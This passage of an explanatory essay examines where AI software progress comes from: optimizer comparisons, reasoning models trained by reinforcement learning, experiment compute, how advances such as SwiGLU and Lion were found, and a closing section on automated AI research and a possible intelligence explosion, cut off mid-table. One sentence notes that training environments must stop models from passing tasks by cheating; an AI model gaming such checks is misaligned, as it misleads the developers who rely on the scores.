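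An optimizer's benefit may also appear only after post-training. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares models with 1.2 billion parameters, pretrained on eight times the usual amount of text and then fine-tuned on example answers. After fine-tuning with AdamW, the model pretrained with AdamW averaged 25.2% on four tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, and the model pretrained with Muon averaged 28.5%. Using Muon for both stages gave 31.5%. Wen and colleagues had found no benchmark gain at this size, but they tested models before fine-tuning, on easier questions. The repeated trials in *The Ephemeral Cost* varied only the fine-tuning, so one lucky pretraining run could explain some of the gap. Judging by its title, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that the comparison changes direction with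 the amount of pretraining data, which is another reason for caution.

An optimizer that needs fewer tokens doesn't always train faster. Akhtar and colleagues trained language models with 18 million and 34 million parameters, and Muon always reached a lower loss than AdamW from the same text. But Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time, so AdamW did better on language when both optimizers ran for the same time. Muon still did better on images, where its advantage per example was larger. The language result probably doesn't apply to commercial models, because each update used only 4,096 tokens. Much of Muon's extra computation doesn't grow with batch size, so it is a far smaller share of the total when batches are large.

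Akhtar and colleagues also estimated how well Muon and AdamW perform with little tuning. With one setting chosen at random from 23, Muon's average loss during training was 13.7% worse than with its best setting, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten settings to choose from, both were within 1% of their best. AdamW is therefore a safer choice for someone who can run only one or two trials.

In his 2026 review, Ranganath still describes AdamW as the standard optimizer for language models. Developers have spent years making it run efficiently on large clusters, and a new optimizer that needs 10% less training text may not be worth switching to.

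### SGD can match Adam on small batches

Adam's own advantage over SGD may depend on tuning and batch size. Researchers had reported that SGD could not train Transformer language models. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 short passages. Once they had tuned the learning rate and momentum, SGD did about as well as Adam with the smallest batches but fell further behind as batches grew. SGD finished ahead of Adam on a model with a billion parameters when they used batches of 16 passages.

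Their explanation uses a simplified Adam that moves each parameter by a fixed amount, in a direction set only by the sign of its gradient. Suppose a parameter's true gradient is 0.1, and the noise from a single passage has a standard deviation of 1. One passage gives the right sign 54% of the time, so right and wrong moves nearly cancel, and the average progress is 8% of a full step. Averaging 100 passages cuts the noise to 0.1, so the sign is right 84% of the time and average progress rises to 68%. SGD moves in proportion to the gradient itself, which averages 0.1 for any batch size, so a larger batch makes its steps steadier but not longer. A higher learning rate could lengthen them, but only until training becomes unstable.

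Older explanations fit these results less well. For example, the popular account that SGD learns too slowly from rare words doesn't easily explain why SGD does well with small batches, where those words are just as rare. Adam became the standard long before researchers agreed on why it works, which supports the sceptics' view that trial and error came before understanding.

SGD's wins may also be partly due to a weak baseline. Srećković and colleagues fixed the window over which Adam averages squared gradients at about 20 updates. In Semenov and colleagues' long runs, that setting did worse than a longer window. A short window should hurt most when batches are small and gradients are noisy, so a better-tuned Adam might have stayed ahead.

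### The most that optimizers could explain

The re-tests put an approximate upper limit on how much optimizers have contributed. AdamW appeared in 2017 and Muon in 2024. If we credit those seven years with a 1.4x gain, the largest that Wen and colleagues measured, and assume that software as a whole improved 3x a year, the optimizers' share on a logarithmic scale is

$$\frac{\ln 1.4}{7 \times \ln 3} \approx 4\%$$

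If total progress were only 1.5x a year, the low end of the published estimates, the share would be 12%. With a 1.1x gain and total progress of 3x a year, the share would be about 1%.

To cover the whole deep learning era, we can add the move from SGD to AdamW, which Gundlach and colleagues measured as a 67% gain in a small Transformer. Multiplying 1.67 by 1.4 gives 2.3x, roughly a tenth of their 3,360x total on a logarithmic scale. If Muon's claimed 2x were right, the share would be about 15%. These figures are generous because Muon appeared after the period the total covers, but they assume that AdamW's gain over SGD is no larger in big models than in the small one.

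But these shares measure only arithmetic, and Adam's main contribution may be letting developers use many chips at once. The billion-parameter model on which SGD beat Adam used about 16,000 tokens per update. At that batch size, training on 15 trillion tokens would take more than 900 million updates. Updates must run one after another, so even at ten a second the run would last almost three years, however many chips the developer had. With batches of 4 million tokens, it would take fewer than 4 million updates. If SGD needs small batches in large models too, Adam made much larger training runs practical, and researchers who estimate software progress count that benefit as growth in compute.

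## Whether reasoning models were a new idea or more compute

Most tests of data, architectures and optimizers concern pretraining. Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from post-training, as developers train models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI previewed the first of these reasoning models, o1, in September 2024. It did far better on mathematics and science tests than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, without using much more training compute. But reasoning models use far more compute for each answer. Researchers who estimate software progress usually count only training compute, so they attribute the benefit of that extra compute to better software.

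### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses problems that a program can grade, such as an equation with a known solution or a programming task with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, writing a chain of reasoning and then a final answer. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The optimizer then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, and the updated model tries the next problems.

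A common version compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average reward $\bar{r}$ for that problem:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with under 2% for a model that solves it 0.1% of the time.

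Nobody has to show the model how to reason at this stage. Any habit that leads to more right answers, such as checking a step or starting again, becomes more common.

### Compute spent on the answer

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to answer. Every token takes another pass through the network, so a longer chain of reasoning lets the model do more calculation and build on results it has already written down. A developer can also use more inference compute by sampling many answers. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 64 independent attempts will include a right answer about 96% of the time, but someone still has to recognise which answer is right.

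Each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of points to a model's score until it approaches the maximum. Repeated guessing can produce a similar curve. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord points out that this makes OpenAI's published chart for o1 hard to distinguish from one produced by brute force. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

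### The case that this was an idea

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute a GPT model would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Across several models and tests, their estimates of the gain mostly fall between 1x and 100x, centered on about 10x. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

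That is a large gain but not an unusual one for post-training. Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the post-training improvements they surveyed helped on a relevant benchmark as much as multiplying training compute by more than five, and some by more than 20. Many of those improvements helped with only a few kinds of task. Reasoning helped more widely, with essentially no benefit on only about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked. Creative writing was one of the areas with little improvement. Ho and Berg also suggest that reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer on the benchmarks they used, but they call their estimates highly uncertain, partly because they had so few models to compare.

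OpenAI's choices also suggest that the new methods saved training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks. In Epoch's rough example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, OpenAI could have used the new techniques to match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

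These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiment compute and training data to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale. So although the idea made each model cheaper to train, learning how to use it seems to have been expensive.

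Capabilities also improved faster in these years. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The speed-up began five months before o1 appeared, so it only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models. Developers were also spending more on post-training and inference, so the faster rise would be expected whether reasoning models were a new idea or more compute.

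### The case that this was more compute

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. Like Ho and Berg, he compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. He estimated how well the newer model would do if it wrote no more tokens than the older one. He credited the improvement at that length to training and the rest to inference compute.

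| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg credited about half the gain to training. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so that half includes some gain from extra inference.

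Ord's shares depend on counting the gain from training before the gain from longer answers. He notes that the training taught the model to make good use of chains up to 30 times as long. If the older model would have gained nothing by writing more, longer answers on MATH would add 0 points when counted before the training and 28 when counted after it. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives longer answers 14 of the 34 points, or 41%. The same calculation gives 31% for GPQA and 46% for Mock AIME. The older model would probably have gained something from longer answers, which would put the shares between these figures and Ord's, but his data include that model at only one answer length.

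In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold gives the same gain as increasing inference compute 100-fold. Large increases were feasible at first because developers started with so little reinforcement learning compute, but he expects them to become impractical soon.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls quickly. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that higher spending per task can mean the tasks are larger. If a job costs ten times as much to run on a model but would also take a person ten times as long, the model's cost relative to human labour hasn't changed.

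Reinforcement learning also needs training environments. Each consists of a task, the tools to attempt it and a program that scores the result. A software project with hidden tests is one example. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and suggests that they can't go faster partly because environments take time to build. Like expert-written answers, environments look much like an input, since more money buys more of them, but someone still has to design tasks that teach general skills and that a model can't pass by cheating.

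### What the pretrained model has to know already

Reinforcement learning works poorly on weak models, because a model that never succeeds gives it nothing to reinforce. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model, from 3% to only 12%, while its developer's ordinary instruction training produced a version that scored 58%. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math, which is specialised in mathematics, from 52% to 74%, about the same as that model's instruction-trained version. Size alone can't explain the contrast, but different teams did the reinforcement learning, so their recipes may explain part of it.

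In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically with chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. Models pretrained on more games performed better at the start of reinforcement learning and improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning grew with the total compute budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter chess model.

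If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it learned in pretraining, then pretraining deserves much of the credit for reasoning models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for and against that premise in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. Reinforcement learning usually raised the success rate on a single attempt, but it often lowered the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

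Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the two models used when each answered 240 questions 16 times. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average against 3.24. Yet about 13% of its answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the original model compared every pair of positions in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original model would never use that search.

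Making a rare success common is valuable even if the model learns no new strategies. A single attempt can then replace hundreds of attempts and a method for picking the right one, which saves inference compute.

### Slopes and ceilings

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which design choices matter as compute grows. That is four times the GPU-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning of its model R1-Zero, and on newer chips. They fitted the share of problems solved, $R$, to a curve that levels off:

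$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C$ is the reinforcement learning compute, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. If $B$ is 2, a run that uses three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ already achieves 90% of the possible gain.

Some choices raised the ceiling, including two newer loss functions, larger batches and longer answers. The most striking gain came from doing the last step of the network's calculation with 32-bit numbers, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This helped because one set of chips generates the attempts and another trains on them, and small differences between their calculations had been disrupting the training. Other choices mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. For example, letting the model keep generating attempts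 during updates left fewer chips idle.

A higher ceiling is hard to express as a compute-equivalent gain. If the fitted curves are right, the lower-precision version could not have reached 0.55 with any amount of reinforcement learning, so the gain for that target is infinite. But a developer could also start from a larger model. When Khatri and colleagues did so, the larger model outperformed the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

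They combined the best choices, all from existing methods, into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time. Most of these ablations reached nearly the same ceiling, and even changing the number format made little difference to the smaller model. The improvements overlapped, as Gundlach and colleagues had found in pretraining. Some methods that led in short runs fell behind in longer ones, so researchers relying on short runs could have chosen the wrong method. Extrapolating the curves helped with this, since a fit to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

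It is less clear how widely such predictions work. Shen and colleagues warn that a run's ceiling can't be determined if the run stops early, and Cheng and colleagues found that forecast accuracy varied with the training problems and the test. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) made good predictions for two video games with up to 100 times more compute. In one game, however, the best model size did not always grow with compute, and they doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

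### Claimed gains under equal evaluation

After DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many teams announced better ways to train small reasoning models. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested these models on the same software and hardware, with suitable settings for each. A popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. The standard deviation of scores across random seeds was 5 to 15 points, and changing only the computer moved some scores by up to 8 points.

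Many of the claimed gains disappeared in the re-test. One team had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points over a small model distilled from R1, but its three versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original model. Of the methods applied to that model, only DeepScaleR gave clear gains across benchmarks, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning produced significant gains when teams started from models without reasoning training, though these were usually smaller than the gains from ordinary instruction training.

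Training on reasoning written by larger models was the most reliable method. One 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 53% on AIME 2024, compared with 12% for the instruction-trained version of its base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as evidence that the technique is mature. Like other kinds of distillation, though, it depends on the compute that went into the larger model.

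These re-tests count against many small variations on reinforcement learning, but not against the basic method. The models were small, and several had already learned from R1, so further training had less to add. The gains studied by Ord and by Ho and Berg were also much larger than the differences that disappeared in the re-tests.

### The experiment nobody has published

No public study separates the contributions of method, data and compute to post-training. Khatri and colleagues varied methods and compute but mostly used one set of mathematics problems, and left the effects of training data and pretraining compute to future work. Shen and colleagues varied pretraining and reinforcement learning compute but not the training method. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds total compute roughly fixed and varies how that compute is divided, including the share used to score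 answers.

In a fuller study, researchers would start from one pretrained model and train it with every combination of older and newer methods and older and newer problem sets, at several compute budgets. They would count the compute used to generate and score attempts, and the compute of any teacher model. They would test every version, including the original pretrained model, at the same range of answer lengths. This would show how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one on the same problems, and how much of the remaining gain comes from better problems or longer answers. Repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger pretrained models would show whether the new method's gain grows with scale. Ord notes that people inside the leading companies could easily separate the effects of training and inference, because they have both the reasoning models and the models from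 which those were trained.

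## How algorithmic advances are found

AI developers use compute to train models and to work out how to train them. Sceptics argue that the second use is unavoidable because researchers find algorithmic advances through compute-intensive trial and error. This claim could mean that no theory predicted an advance, that researchers tried many candidates for each one they kept, or that they needed large training runs to confirm that an advance worked.

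An advance can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A researcher might guess right on the first try without any theory, or derive a method on paper that only a huge run can test. A lack of theory doesn't in itself require compute, so what AI systems could discover with a fixed number of chips depends more on how many candidates they would have to try and how large the confirming runs must be.

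### Ideas without a theory

The best-known admission that theory played little part comes from Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), he tested new versions of one of the Transformer's layers and found that several lowered the loss. He did not explain why they worked and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". One of them, SwiGLU, is now standard in large language models.

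Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, complained about this way of working in December 2017, in a prize speech at the field's largest conference. He said machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made real advances in metalworking, glass and dyes, but their explanations were wrong. Rahimi didn't want people to build systems for health care or public debate on methods that nobody understood. He asked for more simple experiments and simple theorems.

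One of his examples was batch normalization. Its inventors said it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable during training, and Rahimi objected that nobody had shown this. The next year, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after the normalization. This made each layer's inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization, but the noisy network still trained faster, so the inventors' explanation was at best incomplete.

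Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that Rahimi's charge was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers usually build things before anyone can explain them. Telescopes came before a theory of optics, and steam engines came before thermodynamics. He added that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than a decade because the theory was lacking, even though the networks worked.

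LeCun agreed that theory had fallen behind practice, though he disputed that the lack of theory was a fault. Their agreement on this point is good evidence for this part of the sceptics' claim, since the two men disagreed about almost everything else, but it doesn't show that the advances were expensive to find.

### Letting a program search

Researchers have also automated trial and error, which makes it easier to see how much computation it takes. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le trained one network to write descriptions of other networks. A program built each described network, trained it on small images and used its accuracy as the first network's reward. The search tested 12,800 designs on 800 GPUs over about four weeks, and its best design roughly matched the best human designs.

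Architecture search later contributed to progress. EfficientNet, the most efficient image network in Hernandez and Brown's study, was developed from a small design that a search had found. But people had chosen the building blocks that the search could combine. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found in 2019 that combining such blocks at random worked about as well as several leading search methods. Much of the designs' quality therefore came from the blocks people had chosen.

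The optimizer Lion came from a search with many more options. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched among short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. When they tried more than two million random programs on a test that took little compute, the best was still much worse than AdamW.

They therefore used an evolutionary search:

1. Fill a population of 1,000 programs with copies of AdamW.
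2. Pick two programs at random and copy the one that trains a small network better.
3. Change the copy by inserting, deleting or altering one line.
4. Add the copy to the population, remove the oldest program and repeat.

Each search took about three days on 100 of Google's TPU v2 chips and produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Many were equivalent to earlier ones, so only about a tenth needed testing. With repeated searches, the total was about 3,000 chip-days.

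Programs that did well on the small test often did badly on larger ones. Chen and colleagues ran the survivors on a task ten times larger, then ran those that still beat the baseline on a task 100 times larger. People then simplified the winning program. They deleted steps that made no difference and noticed that three of its lines only calculated whether a number was positive or negative. Lion is short enough to write out:

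$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\text{sign}\big(0.9\,m_t + 0.1\,g_t\big)$$

As in AdamW, $g_t$ is the gradient, $m_t$ its running average, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Each parameter moves by the same amount, and only the direction depends on the gradients. People had already designed a similar optimizer, signSGD, by hand. Google uses Lion in its search advertising system, though in Chen and colleagues' largest language tests it matched an older optimizer's loss.

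This search fits the sceptics' description of trial and error better than any other example here, yet confirming the result probably took more compute than finding it. Chen and colleagues mention target tasks that need days of training on 512 TPU v4 chips. A v4 chip is about six times as fast as a v2, so the search used roughly as much compute as one day of training on those 512 chips.

### Why researchers run large tests

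Small tests can mislead people as well as programs. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Some methods also show their value only in larger models. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a Transformer uses. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little until models grew. Likewise, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time.

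Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now come close to frontier scale. Josephson replies that a leading company's "small" experiment may now use hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago.

### Most research compute goes to experiments

Spending gives a rough idea of how much AI companies experiment. Using press reports of figures shown to investors, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Only about a tenth went to the final training runs of released models.

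*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) made similar estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public. Two other papers made more direct measurements for open models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counted the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) used training logs that the French laboratory Kyutai shared for Moshi, its model for spoken conversation.

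| Developer or model | What the researchers measured | Share used by final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending, about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–2025 | Spending, $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, 2024–2025 | Spending, $141 million | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours, 8.3 million | 17.8% |
| Moshi | GPU-hours | Under 4% |

The company figures are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about the training cost of its video model, and the share falls to about 12% if video models are excluded. Chips also tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments may account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

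A bigger problem for the sceptics' argument is that the rest, roughly 77–96%, doesn't all go to discovering methods. According to Denain and Wu, it also covers synthetic data and the companies' unreleased models. For Olmo 3, much of it went to making known methods work together. Experiments used 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, but 97.5% in the stage where the team chose a mixture of high-quality text and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the theory of reinforcement learning is "less developed", so the team had to use more compute to run multiple experiments and find good hyperparameters for each model.

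Moshi provides better evidence about new ideas because some of its parts were more novel than others. Kyutai used about 6.5 times the compute of the final run to develop the fairly standard language model inside Moshi, but about 40 times for the main speech model, which had few precedents. Design and tuning took 71% of the project's compute, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Most runs used little compute, since 13% of the runs accounted for 89% of the total.

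MiniMax and Z.ai are behind the frontier, but they don't spend most of their compute on final training runs, as they would if copying others removed the need for experiments. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that learning from the leaders saves them only part of the cost. Developers seem to need many experiments even when they know roughly what works.

### Large advances from small experiments

The most important ideas nevertheless first appeared on modest hardware. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention, and most of its models trained for about five days on a single GPU. Even at the chip's full speed, that is only about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per model.

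*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, by Kaiming He and colleagues, introduced residual connections in 2015. They used two GPUs to train networks with up to 110 layers, and one with more than 1,000, on small images. The 152-layer network behind their winning entry in that year's ImageNet contest took about $10^{19}$ FLOP to train. The original Transformer trained on one machine with eight GPUs, which took 12 hours for the standard version and three and a half days for the larger one.

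At least two of these ideas came from reasoning about a specific problem rather than from blind trial and error. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that translation programs did badly on long sentences because they squeezed each sentence into a fixed-size list of numbers, so they let the program look back at every word. Kaiming He and colleagues reasoned that a deep network should do at least as well as a shallow one, because its extra layers could simply copy their input, so they made copying easy. Neither group had a general theory of learning to work from.

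*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether such cases are typical. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it estimates the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. The table shows some of these estimates.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the published experiments | Compared with training GPT-3 |
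|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP | 1/8,000 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | 1/560 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | 1/500 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law | 2022 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 1/3 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 1.2 times |

About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if each team's total compute had been limited to the amount used to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100 chips, but not entirely the same half. Nine of the innovations, mostly ways to divide training among many chips, needed very little compute but often dozens or hundreds of chips. Barnett's full list implies that only a little over a third would have met both limits.

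Counting innovations treats them as equally useful, but a few contributed far more than the rest. In Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown, the Transformer produced 72% of the logarithmic gain up to 2023, and the corrected scaling law produced 16%. The Transformer is among the items on Barnett's list that took the least compute, while the scaling law took about 2,600 times as much. So only one of the two most important advances needed large-scale experiments. This makes sense, because learning how to train large models requires training some fairly large ones.

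Barnett's figures leave out failed and preliminary experiments, which could account for most of the compute. But even if the Transformer's inventors used 40 times as much compute as they reported, the ratio for Moshi's main model, they would have needed only about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, a two-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. That multiple is probably too high, since the published total already includes many ablations. Counting unpublished failures is therefore unlikely to make the Transformer an example of frontier-scale trial and error. Such failures matter more for the sceptics' claim about the field, because many other teams were testing designs that never caught on.

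Among published innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If this continues to 2028, the median for these innovations will reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. Ideas may be getting harder to confirm, but researchers may also be running bigger tests simply because they can, and Barnett expects they would use less compute if it were scarce. Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster still, about fivefold a year, so a typical published innovation takes a smaller fraction of the compute of a frontier run than it used to.

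His list also leaves out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. It counts only the papers that introduced each idea, not the later experiments that persuaded developers to rely on it.

### Where theory came first

In a few cases, researchers derived a method before they tested it. The rule that a network's starting parameters should have a variance of $2/n$ came from a calculation of how signals grow from layer to layer. FlashAttention came from an analysis of how data moves within a chip.

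Rules for transferring hyperparameters from small to large models are a better test, because developers had usually found these settings by trial and error. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, so the best rate for a small model may ruin the training of a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to prevent this.

The main idea is about how sums grow. A unit in the network multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a parameter and adds up the results. At the start, the parameters are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. An update is not random. It moves the parameters in directions related to the inputs, so the changes reinforce each other and their sum grows as $n$. With an optimizer like Adam, which moves each parameter by about the learning rate $\eta$, one update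 changes the unit's output by roughly

$$\Delta y \propto n\,\eta$$

If a network becomes ten times wider and the learning rate stays the same, each update changes the output ten times as much. Dividing the learning rate of the layers responsible by ten cancels the effect. With this and similar rules for the other layers, a learning rate that suits a narrow network also suits a wide one.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters, then used the same settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining. The calculation applies only to width, so the team relied on experiments for depth, batch size and length of training.

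Researchers still needed trial and error here, but theory let them run the trials on a model more than 100 times smaller, so tuning a large model doesn't have to be expensive. This helps less with the problem Paino described, because some ideas work only in small models, even with good settings.

### How SwiGLU became standard

The layer that Shazeer attributed to divine benevolence has a longer history, in which insight, search and scale each played a part. Besides attention, every Transformer block contains a layer that processes each token separately. The usual version multiplies the token's numbers $x$ by a table of parameters $W_1$, applies a nonlinear function $f$ and multiplies by a second table $W_2$. A gated version has another table, $V$:

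$$W_2\, f(W_1 x) \quad\text{becomes}\quad W_2\,\big(f(W_1 x) \odot V x\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists number by number, so one list acts as a gate that controls how much of the other gets through.

The idea came from LSTMs, which had used gates since the 1990s. In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016), Yann Dauphin and colleagues at Facebook moved the gate into a network without a running memory. They argued that the training signal can pass back through one of the two lists the gate multiplies without shrinking at every layer, because that list has no nonlinear function applied to it.

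The function $f$ came from an automated search that Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le ran in 2017. They tested candidate nonlinear functions on a small image network. The best, which they called Swish, was $z$ multiplied by a smooth step function of $z$. Other researchers had already proposed the same function by hand.

Shazeer combined the two. He trained Transformers of about 220 million parameters with eight versions of the layer, three without gates and five with them, and made the gated layers narrower to keep the number of parameters the same. All five gated versions beat all three ungated ones. SwiGLU, which uses Swish, had a loss of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for the original layer. A gated version with a hand-designed function reached 1.633, and one with no nonlinear function reached 1.648. Most of the gain came from the gate, and almost none from the automated search.

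In the 2021 re-test by Narang and colleagues, SwiGLU lowered the loss more than any other nonlinear function. Google then used it in PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters, and cited Shazeer's experiments as the reason. PaLM took about 4,500 times as much compute as those experiments. A year later, Meta followed PaLM in using SwiGLU for the first Llama model.

SwiGLU was chosen without large training runs, which came later. Nobody could fully explain why it worked, but researchers had a reason for introducing the gate, and testing eight candidates was enough to show that it helped. SwiGLU was also an easy case because its benefit was already visible in a small model. A small-scale test of multi-query attention or reasoning training would have given little reason to adopt either.

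## What this history implies for self-improvement

Suppose AI systems could do all the work of the people who improve AI software, and the stock of chips stopped growing. Better software would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each one would take more work than the last. It is hard to tell from the history which effect would be stronger, because developers have never had to work with a fixed stock of chips for long.

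### Returns to research effort

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the two effects with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers the second doubling takes.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Time | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Time |
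|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
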